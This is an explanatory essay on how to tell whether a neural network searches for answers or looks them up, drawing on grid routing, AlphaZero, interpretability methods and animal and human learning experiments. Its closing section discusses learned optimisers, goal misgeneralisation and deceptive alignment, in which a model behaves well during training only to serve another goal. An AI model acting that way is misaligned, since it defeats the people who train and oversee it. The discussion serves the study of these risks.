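# Search versus lookup in neural networks whose behaviour matches

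## What is the difference between searching for an answer and looking it up?

A computer program can find an answer by search or by lookup. A program that searches generates candidate answers, evaluates them against a criterion and selects one. A program that looks an answer up retrieves the output stored for its input. A chess program is searching when it tries out thousands of continuations before it moves, and looking up when it finds the position in a book of openings and plays the recommended move. Anyone who can read the code of a hand-written program can tell which of the two it does.

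Neural networks are harder to classify because nobody writes their procedures down. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs score well on examples, and any procedure that scores well may be the result. Two networks can therefore agree on every input that anyone has tried while one searches and the other retrieves. Researchers in AI safety care about this partly because the two might disagree on untried inputs. They are also concerned that a network that searches for outputs scoring high on an objective it represents internally (a learned optimiser) may pose its own dangers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that whether a system is an optimiser in this sense depends on the algorithm inside it, not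 on its inputs and outputs.

### Heuristics and compact algorithms

Plenty of procedures are neither search nor lookup. Consider long addition. To add 4,786 and 2,957, a pupil adds 6 and 7, writes 3, carries 1, and works leftwards to 7,743. The pupil never proposes possible totals and tests them, and has no memory of this particular sum. A table of every sum of two numbers below 10,000 would need 100 million entries, whereas long addition needs the hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. It is a compact algorithm: a short general procedure that computes the answer directly, with neither a stored table of answers nor a comparison of candidates. (The single-digit sums are themselves a small table, so a compact algorithm can have lookup among its parts.)

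Stored heuristics are many learned rules of thumb, each covering some inputs, that together give answers without search. The 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish used a partly handmade counterpart to score positions. As *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes, it measured features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. Each feature alone is a weak guide to who is winning, but the sum is a decent guide in "quiet" positions, where no capture or check is pending. The sum is unreliable in other positions, which is one reason Stockfish also searched.

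Heuristics range from those that cover only a handful of inputs, which are close to table entries, to those that cover nearly all inputs, which are close to compact algorithms. So evidence that a network does not search is not evidence that it looks answers up.

The definition of search must also require more than picking the maximum of a list of scores. In a comment on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of a post discussed below, one reader observes that a language model set always to output its most probable next word does this. If that were enough, every image classifier would be searching. But a classifier has no separate evaluation step, because one learned function outputs all the scores together, and nothing works out a candidate and then checks how good it is.

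### Finding a route on a 5 by 5 grid

A traveller on a five-by-five grid moves one square at a time, left, right, up or down. Fixed walls between some neighbouring squares block the way, but every square can be reached from every other. The task is to produce a shortest route from a given start to a given goal.

A lookup program can do this with a table. The table has 600 entries, one for each pairing of 25 possible starts with 24 possible goals. Each entry only needs to hold the first step of a shortest route, since the program can look up the next step from the next square. Suppose a wall runs between the second and third columns along the bottom two rows, the traveller starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is two squares to the right. The program gets the traveller around the wall by retrieving six entries in turn (right, up, up, right, down, down), without using a map.

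Breadth-first search works from the map, without a table. It marks the starting square, then every square one step away, then every unmarked square one step from those, and so on, recording which square it reached each one from. In this layout it marks the goal in the sixth round, and tracing the records backwards gives the same detour. The candidates are partial routes, and the criterion is whether a route ends at the goal. Because the algorithm generates shorter routes first, the first to reach the goal is a shortest one.

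The same task also illustrates the other two categories, compact algorithms and heuristics. On a grid with no walls, a compact algorithm can subtract the column numbers, step that far sideways, then do the same vertically with the row numbers. On the grid with walls, two heuristics such as "step towards the goal if nothing is in the way" and "follow a wall upwards until it ends" would get many of the 600 cases right and some wrong.

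Running breadth-first search outwards from each of the 25 goals would fill in the table, which would then hold the results of earlier searches. The storage needed grows roughly as the square of the number of locations, so a grid of 100 by 100 squares needs nearly 100 million entries. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015), a survey of methods for road maps, describes this kind of first-step table and judges it prohibitively large unless compressed. Engineers also combine search and lookup. *AOC-CBS* (2026), which plans paths for many moving agents at once, computes and stores the lowest path cost between every two locations beforehand, then uses these figures to steer a search towards promising routes.

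### Optimising for each input, or in advance

The table moves the work of searching from the moment of the question to some earlier time. Beren Millidge built a general distinction on that shift in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), a blog post that people working on AI safety have discussed a good deal. Direct optimisation computes the best response afresh for each new situation. In the notation of Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, it solves

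$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y; x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ a candidate answer, and $f$ a score to make as small as possible. On the grid, $x$ is the map with a start and a goal, $y$ is a route, and $f$ is its length, counted as infinite if the route crosses a wall or misses the goal. Every new $x$ is a new problem to solve.

Amortised optimisation fits one function to many solved cases:

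$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \left\lVert y^\star(x) - \hat{y}_\theta(x) \right\rVert^2$$

$\hat{y}_\theta$ is the function, usually a neural network, with parameters $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs drawn from a distribution $p(x)$, and the rest is the squared distance between the known solution and the function's output. (Millidge writes a general loss in place of the squared distance, which suits answers that cannot sensibly be subtracted from one another, such as routes. The post's formulas also have "argmax" where they should have a minimum.) After training, the answer to a new input is $\hat{y}_{\theta^\star}(x)$, which takes one evaluation of the function and does not use the objective $f$. Amos also describes a variant that needs no solved cases and adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of $f(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x)$ small. This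 variant uses $f$ during training, but a fully amortised model still does not use it afterwards.

Amortised optimisation spreads the work of training over many later problems, and it can be much faster than solving each one directly. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network returned solutions to a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's post pointed out a more familiar case in language models. Suppose a developer has a reward model, a network trained to score answers. The developer can have the language model write many answers to a question and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimisation and also plainly search. Or the developer can use the same scores to train the language model until a single attempt tends to score well, which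 is amortised optimisation.

Direct and amortised optimisation do not correspond exactly to search and lookup. Some optimisation problems have an exact formula for their solution, as Amos notes of certain estimation problems with bell-curve distributions. Applying the formula solves the problem afresh for each input without comparing candidates, so the method is a compact algorithm. Amortised training determines what a network is fitted to, but not how the network computes it. The 600-entry table is an amortised solution with a separate parameter for every question, but a fitted network might equally contain heuristics or a compact algorithm. Millidge allows that it might even contain a direct optimiser, if running one is the best way to reproduce the solved cases, but expects this to be difficult for networks with a fixed number of layers and no loops. Another commenter in the LessWrong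 discussion thought this too confident, arguing that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs.

### Tree search with a learned guide

Many of the strongest game-playing programs combine both kinds of optimisation. Their learned parts are a policy, which maps situations to actions, and a value function, which estimates how good a situation or an action is. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses a single network for both, written $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. Given a position $s$, the network outputs a probability for each move ($\mathbf{p}$) and an estimate of the game's result ($v$).

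AlphaZero combines its network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path down the tree of possible moves, favouring moves that have had few visits so far, that the policy rates as probable, and that have led to good values in earlier simulations. When the path reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the procedure uses that estimate to update the value of every move along the path. AlphaZero then chooses its move according to how often the simulations visited each available one. This is search by any definition, but it relies on the network's amortised guesses to propose moves and evaluate positions. This guidance saves a great deal of computation. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of the 100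 games they played.

The influence also runs the other way. AlphaZero learns by playing itself, and after each game training changes the parameters to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p}$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the value estimate $v$ towards the actual result $z$. The second pulls the policy $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the distribution over moves that the tree search arrived at. So the search supplies the solved cases, the network amortises them, and the next search starts from better guesses. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) adds a practical condition: a search that merely repeats the network's first preference teaches the policy very little.

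In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to imitate a planner in simulated control of moving bodies. The policy performed as well as the planner, even with the planning procedure removed. This result doesn't show what the policy does internally. Claims about a program of AlphaZero's type therefore need to distinguish the whole program from its network. The whole program searches because its designers built it to. Whether the network would still do anything like searching without the tree search is an open empirical question.

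### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The distribution $p(x)$ in the amortised formula represents the kind of input used in training. Inputs of that kind are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically are out-of-distribution. A new input can still be in-distribution. For example, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. A new maze with a red door is in-distribution, while one with a blue door is out-of-distribution.

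Millidge expects direct and amortised systems to behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. An amortised system can only extend the function it has fitted, and current networks do this poorly for inputs far from their training data. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can produce behaviour quite unlike anything it has done before. This argument rests on the definitions and concerns pure cases. Applying it to a network whose internal procedure is unknown requires first finding out what the network is doing.

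### Looking inside a network

To tell search from lookup, researchers examine activations, the numbers a network's internal units produce as it processes an input. Three methods recur in the evidence.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept, such as whether a chess player's king is in danger, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on fresh examples, the information is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the network may still not use this information, since the output of later layers need not depend on everything earlier layers compute. A powerful enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

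Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part of its computation. The experimenter removes that part by setting its activations to zero or to their average, then measures how much worse the output gets. This can push the network into states that never occur in normal running, and it can understate a part's importance when other parts compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite an experiment in which other parts compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

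Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with values from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The next step is to run it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one chosen set of activations with the saved ones, and to see whether the answer moves towards "Paris". The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so a shift points to activations that carry information about the landmark, and leaves aside those that deal with grammar or with the fact that the answer is a place. In symbols, the effect of a set of components $S$ is

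$$s_S(x) = M\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - M\big(f_\theta(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where $M$ measures the output, for example the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris", and $\tilde{h}_S$ stands for the saved activations.

Patching activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs them. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting only one changes nothing, and an experimenter who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Even a large effect needs to be compared with a baseline. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examines how much of the effect would follow from any disturbance of the same size in the same place.

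A probe might read a chess network's later moves from its activations, and patching might show that its present move depends on them. That would establish look-ahead, the use of future moves in choosing the present one, but a network could do this by following a single remembered line of play. To show search, an experimenter would also have to find at least two candidate moves inside the network, along with an evaluation of each, and show that changing an evaluation changes which move the network chooses.

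## If two models give the same outputs, what can still differ?

Two models that agree on every possible input must also agree on any new one. So a claim that two matching models "generalise differently" can mean either that someone compared them on only some inputs and they differ on others, or that something besides the input changes, such as the models' parameters or the time they have to compute.

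Researchers usually observe matching behaviour on a test set, so the models may still differ on other inputs, and some networks that agree throughout training do diverge later. Agreement on every possible input is a much stronger condition, and researchers can check it case by case only when there are few enough inputs to list. On the walled five-by-five grid, the 600-entry table and breadth-first search meet this condition if they break ties between equally short routes the same way.

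Even there, the table and the search agree only if the layout of walls is fixed rather than part of the input, because the table holds answers for just one layout. A five-by-five grid has 40 borders between neighbouring squares, each with or without a wall, so there are $2^{40}$ layouts, or about 1.1 trillion. A table for all of them would need up to 660 trillion entries (somewhat fewer in practice, since some layouts cut squares off), while breadth-first search handles every layout with the same few lines of code.

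### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a giant table to argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether something is intelligent. He was arguing against a refined version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under the refined version, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever a person might type is intelligent.

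Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. It repeats this each time the judge replies, matching the whole conversation so far. Block calls this a "string-searching" machine, but it does lookup. It never evaluates a reply, because the programmers did all the evaluating in advance. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed during the hour.

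The obvious objection is the size of the list. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. With 100 sentences in an hour, the number of possible conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

Block also describes a machine that needs less storage because it keeps a branching tree with just one reply to each possible remark. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, that tree still has $(10^{15})^{50} = 10^{750}$ branches, while the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ particles. The length of the conversation is in the exponent, so doubling it squares the size of the table.

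Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since the claim he is attacking concerns the concept of intelligence. Requiring the system to avoid this explosive growth might repair the definition, but Block replies that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence.

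A complete table of conversations is logically possible, but no real neural network has anything like the $10^{750}$ parameters needed to store one. A network that converses sensibly about most things therefore cannot be retrieving whole conversations from such a table, though it could still be retrieving fragments and joining them by heuristics. Nobody can test two language models on every input, so when people say that two of them match, they mean that their outputs matched on a sample of inputs.

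Another of Block's examples suggests how to detect copied answers. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in the game against the other. Jones's moves are excellent, but only while both grandmasters keep playing.

### Four tests on the grid

A new goal, a new environment, more computing time, or further training can distinguish search from stored answers. In the grid example, the goal is two squares to the traveller's right, with a wall two squares high in between, and both programs go right, up, up, right, down, down.

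The 600-entry table can handle a new destination, because the destination is one of its inputs. (A 24-entry table built for a single destination would still direct the traveller to the old one.) But suppose the traveller is now pushing a heavy cart and wants whichever of the shortest routes has the fewest turns. The three shortest routes each take six steps, and they have two, three and four turns. The table still returns its stored route, which has three turns. A search program given the new criterion compares all three routes and chooses the one with two turns (up, up, right, right, down, down).

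Extending the wall upwards by one row blocks the stored route after three steps, while breadth-first search, given the new map, finds a way round in eight. If the wall is removed instead, the stored route still arrives, but it takes six steps where two would do. An experimenter who recorded only arrivals would miss this failure. Search also needs an accurate map, and a program that searched the old one would make the same mistakes as the table.

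Breadth-first search needs enough computing time. Here it takes six rounds, and after four it has not found a complete route. Looking up a table entry takes one short operation, so extra time adds nothing. Researchers gave extra computing steps to a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and it solved more levels. This gain does not prove that the network searches, because long addition also needs more time for longer numbers, and it is a compact algorithm that involves no search.

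Suppose each program is trained further on one correct journey around the extended wall. This corrects the table's entries only for the squares along that journey and only for that destination, so entries for other destinations beyond the wall still lead into it. If the search program learns from the same journey where the new piece of wall is, one change to its map alters every route that used to cross there, because the map stores the wall's position once instead of storing its consequences in many separate entries, as the table does.

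A program can pass some of these tests without searching. On a grid without walls, for example, the subtraction rule works for any new destination and never compares two routes. Passing is therefore evidence that a program works out its answers, but it doesn't show whether the program uses search or a compact algorithm.

### Devaluation in rats and mice

Psychologists test whether an animal presses a lever to get food or out of habit by changing its goal. They train the animal to press, make the food less attractive, and watch whether it presses less.

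*Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) describes one procedure. Rats first learned to press levers for food pellets and for a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. The experimenters then ran five two-day cycles. On one day, each rat had 15 minutes with one of the foods, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the other day, it had the other food and a harmless injection of salt water. This put the rats off the food paired with nausea and left the other as a comparison.

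In the usual test, the lever then delivers nothing. If it still delivered the sickening food, a rat that pressed, got the food and stopped would show only that it can learn from a bad experience. With no food delivered, a rat that presses less must be combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that the food makes it sick.

Experiments on animals have found both results. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice drank their fill of a flavoured drink for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking a different one. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (2013), rats kept pressing for a food that now made them ill, although they visited the food tray less often, so they had evidently learned that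 the food was bad. When the lever began to deliver the food again, rats that had received salt water instead of a dopamine-blocking drug pressed less, so direct experience corrected their habit much as retraining corrects an entry in a lookup table.

The evidence conflicts on whether long training turns planning into habit. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* (2012) found no detectable effect of devaluation after extended training in two groups of rats that worked for sweetened alcohol and a third that worked for sugar solution alone. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) found a large effect even after at least 100 sessions, though it varied greatly between individual rats. The 2012 experiment devalued the reward with lithium chloride, while the 2022 one let the rats drink alcohol beforehand, so comparing them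 cannot isolate the effect of training. The 2022 result still shows that long training does not always produce a habit.

Animals that fail the devaluation test are probably repeating a stored response. Animals that pass must be using the current value of the outcome, but they might do this by remembering what one lever produces, without comparing alternatives.

### The two-step task

A task for people separates the two possibilities more finely, using a distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and raises it when a reward follows. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) notes that such a learner has to relearn what to do when the environment's dynamics change. A model-based learner has a model of the environment, which represents where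 each action leads, and uses it to work out the value of each available action when it chooses. Model-based choice is search because it evaluates candidate actions and selects one, while a model-free learner relies on stored values.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people each make 201 pairs of choices. The first choice, between two symbols, led to one of two further pairs of symbols, each pair in a different colour. Each first symbol led to its usual colour 70 per cent of the time and to the other colour 30 per cent. The second choice either paid money or did not, and the chances of payment drifted slowly throughout the experiment.

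The telling trials are those in which a first choice led to the unusual colour and the person then won. Suppose symbol A usually leads to pink and symbol B to blue, and someone picks A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A came before a reward. A model-based learner computes

$$Q_{\text{MB}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, \max_{b} Q(s, b)$$

where $a$ is a first choice, $s$ the colour it leads to, and $b$ a second choice. If the win raises the value of the best blue option by 0.1, then A gains $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ and B gains $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$. The model-based learner therefore shifts towards B, the symbol it did not pick.

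People did some of each. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice ($p < 10^{-8}$), and the strength of this effect depended on whether the colour had been the usual one ($p < 5 \times 10^{-5}$). Daw and colleagues then fitted each person's choices with a weighted mixture:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{MB}}(a) + (1 - w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}(a)$$

The median weight $w$ on the model-based values was 0.39, leaving 0.61 for the model-free ones. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which earlier work had linked to model-free learning, also reflected both kinds of value.

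The 61 per cent may be too high. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) points out that a person might treat a whole sequence, such as "left, then right", as a single option when planning. After a win, the person repeats the sequence whichever colour appeared in the middle. This is planning, but the choices look just like those of model-free learning.

### The successor representation

The opposite confusion is also possible, because stored predictions can produce behaviour that looks like planning. The successor representation is a store of this kind. For each situation, it records how often the agent can expect to be in every other situation from then on. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) defines it as

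$$M^{\pi}(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{I}(s_t = s') \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $s'$ a later one, and $\pi$ the agent's current policy. The term $\mathbb{I}(s_t = s')$ is 1 whenever the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives distant visits less weight. To find the value of a situation, the agent multiplies these expected visits by the reward $r$ in each place:

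$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s, s')\, r(s')$$

As *Reward Bases* observes, an agent that stores $M$ can recompute every value as soon as the rewards change, without simulating any routes. But $M$ has the transitions built into it, so it becomes wrong when they change.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a task that exploits this weakness. People first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. Sequence 1–3–5 is worth 10 points and sequence 2–4–6 is worth 1 point. The sequences then change, and people see the new versions only from pictures 3 and 4 onward. In one condition the rewards swap, so picture 5 is now worth 1 point and picture 6 is worth 10. In the other condition the rewards stay the same but the transitions swap, so 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. Both changes make picture 2 the better start. Finally, people say whether they would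 rather start from 1 or from 2.

A learner that stored only a value for each starting picture would keep preferring 1 in both conditions, while a planner that chained the steps together would switch to 2 in both. An agent with a successor representation would switch only when the rewards changed. After that change, its record for picture 1 would still correctly include a visit to picture 5, now worth 1 point. After the transitions changed, the record would still include that visit, but incorrectly, because the agent would not have started from picture 1 again and updated it.

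When 58 people played 20 such games each, their preferences shifted in both conditions, but more after the rewards changed than after the transitions changed ($t(57) = 2.89$, $p < 0.01$). They also took longer to answer after the transitions changed. No single strategy predicts this pattern, but it fits a mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step planning in which people rely more on the slower planning when the stored predictions are out of date.

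A network that adapts to a new goal may be relying on stored predictions rather than search. An experimenter who suspects search should therefore also change which states lead to which, and tell the network about only one part of the route so that it has to work out the consequences for the rest.

### Networks that draw the same picture

An experimenter can also keep the task the same and change the model itself. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that each produce a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour over its entire range of inputs, at the chosen resolution.

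The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 images, with no set target, and the program randomly altered the networks behind them to produce the next 15. Kumar and colleagues took three of the results (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and rewrote each network in a conventional layered form that performs the same computation. They then trained networks with the same layout, starting from random weights (the parameters on the connections between units), to draw the same pictures. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. After 100,000 steps, the trained networks drew pictures effectively identical to the originals.

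The networks looked very different inside. Because the input is just a position, one can also draw each internal unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted, and particular units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained copy, the units formed an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved networks, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, another made it wink, and another swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight nearly always broke the symmetry and distorted the image. The researchers call the trained networks' internal organisation a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that information about one thing, such as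 the two matching halves of a face, is stored in separate pieces, and "entangled" means that features that should be independent affect one another.

The contrast between these networks is roughly between a compact algorithm, which stores the face's symmetry once and uses it for both sides, and stored heuristics that cover the picture patch by patch. Similarly, a map records a wall once, while a table records the wall's consequences many times. However, none of these networks searches, and none is a table.

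The evidence is mainly a set of images, based on three pictures, for the reader to judge by eye. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples in the paper, though they published the full set of weight variations. They also checked whether the trained networks were just as orderly in combinations of units as opposed to single units, and found the same disorder. A harder problem is that Picbreeder's visitors chose among randomly altered networks. Networks that changed in attractive ways when their weights changed had an advantage at every generation, and gradient descent applied no such pressure. The evolved networks' good response to altered weights may owe a lot to this history, and may not be a general benefit of the right internal structure.

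Kumar and colleagues' claims about generalisation, creativity and later learning are conjecture. They argue that a network which represents symmetry once should learn a second face more easily, and that fractured networks should do worst where training examples are scarce. As a sign of fracture in language models, they cite GPT-3, a model from 2020, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether GPT-4 had learned one general way of adding or had seen enough examples to cover both cases. A more direct test would be to train the evolved skull network and its copy on a new face and count how many examples each needed. They also suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it begins to represent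 symmetry once or just adds more patches.

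## Why would it matter for safety whether a model searches?

The differences between matching models described so far would do little harm. A cart makes an extra turn, or a drawing of a skull loses its symmetry. People who work on AI safety worry about search because a program that searches needs a criterion for choosing among candidates, and if the criterion is wrong, the program will use all its abilities to pursue the wrong result. A table of stored answers has no criterion, so it would probably just give poor answers to questions it does not cover. This contrast is a useful starting point, but it has exceptions on both sides.

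### How training could produce the wrong goal

Training is itself a search, in which gradient descent looks for parameter settings that score well on the training objective, the criterion the programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this search might find a network that also searches, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Such a network is a learned optimiser, and its objective is whatever criterion it uses to rank the plans.

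Nobody specifies that internal objective directly. Training selects a network by its outputs on the training examples, so any internal objective that produces good outputs on those examples is good enough. In the mazes where every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues expect that objectives that fit only the training examples will outnumber those that match the intended objective everywhere, and that some of them will be simpler.

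The wrong objective may also take less computation to pursue than the intended one. In the paper's analogy, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about leaving descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later.

A model whose internal objective differs from the training objective will seem to its programmers to work as long as both objectives lead to the same actions. When the inputs change, the actions may differ. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, a model that searches for routes to red things will find a good route to a red object instead of the door. It still plans well, because it works out a route for the new layout just as it did for the old ones. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which means competently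 pursuing, in new situations, a goal that differs from the intended one.

More varied training would expose the model that seeks red things, but it might not expose every kind of model with the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues consider deceptive alignment especially dangerous, where a capable model represents the training objective accurately but pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Such a model would behave well in training as long as doing so served that other goal.

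On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger distinguishes two problems a developer has to solve. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what people want, and inner alignment means making the model's own objective match the training objective. A developer could specify the reward perfectly and still end up with the model that seeks red things.

Every step of the argument is conditional. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that systems at the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers. They also say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to give a model a coherent objective, though it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Researchers have since presented a Sokoban-playing network as a real example of a learned optimiser, and others have argued that some language models run an optimiser on the examples in their prompts.

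### Competent and incompetent failure

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a trained agent can fail on unfamiliar inputs. It may lose its competence, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. Their slides on the work illustrate loss of competence with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. Changing the picture's contrast corrupts what the agent sees, and it can no longer play properly. They argue that incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

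Pure lookup can produce either kind of failure, so a competent failure does not show that a model searches. In the walled grid, the 600-entry table fails incompetently when the walls change, but the 24-entry table fails competently when its one destination moves, because it still guides the traveller smoothly to the old place.

A model that searches can also fail through incompetence. Search generalises well only if the model can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. AlphaZero's tree search works in new positions partly because the programmers supplied the rules of the game, so it can predict exactly where each move leads. A learned optimiser would have to learn to make its predictions during training, and they could be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations where heuristics fail. Search would produce the failure that Hubinger and colleagues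 fear only if the model could still identify its options and predict their consequences in a new situation, but misjudged how good those consequences were.

Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Malign generalization without internal search*, imagines a more realistic program that fails competently without ranking any options. It identifies which of several situations it is in and carries out the actions stored for that one. Barnett's example is a simulated lunar lander. Two flags mark the landing pad, but in training the pad is also always red, and the lander learns rules about red ground. If red is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right at 50. If red is to the right, it swaps the settings, and if red is directly below, it runs both at 35. When the lander is above a red crater and a blue landing pad, these stored rules steer it competently into the crater.

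Hubinger replied in the comments that such simple examples are possible, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably need optimisation, adding, "I remain pretty uncertain about that". Barnett had anticipated this reply by supposing that the program could call very powerful routines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Another reader objected that finding the fastest route is a search. Barnett agreed, but said that the fault would lie in the switch that decides which routine to run, not in the search. Hubinger would describe the same program as an optimiser whose objective depends on a switch.

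The disagreement affects how researchers should inspect models. If every dangerous model contains an objective that its search uses, researchers could look for that objective and check it. Barnett's lander contains only rules about thrusters, so a safety check that assumed there was an objective would miss the problem. Hubinger answered that a fixed switch is also easy to read, and that the harder case is a model whose objective keeps changing through its own optimisation.

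A co-author of the 2019 paper wrote, in the comments on Barnett's earlier post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), that the paper's primary claim is that a model's goals can differ from its reward. The co-author was "happy to drop" the claim that such models are optimisers. On this view, search is one possible source of the danger and not part of its definition.

Barnett had also argued in that post that people hardly fit the definition of an optimiser, since most of what they do is habit and they usually consider at most three or four alternatives. Another commenter replied by imagining three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol never does, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob spends 23 hours a day like Carol and one hour planning his escape. Bob's mind is more like Carol's, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice, because both will look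 for a way to defeat every layer of security at once. By the same reasoning, a model made mostly of heuristics that searched only occasionally could pose much of the same risk as one that searched constantly, so asking only whether a model searches is too coarse for safety purposes.

### What the CoinRun agents learned

Langosco and colleagues produced competent failures in trained networks using the game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agents with the coin in random reachable places, the agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

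Counting how often an agent gets the coin would hide this failure, because a character running to the right often touches the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible, and their agents did slightly better than that. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

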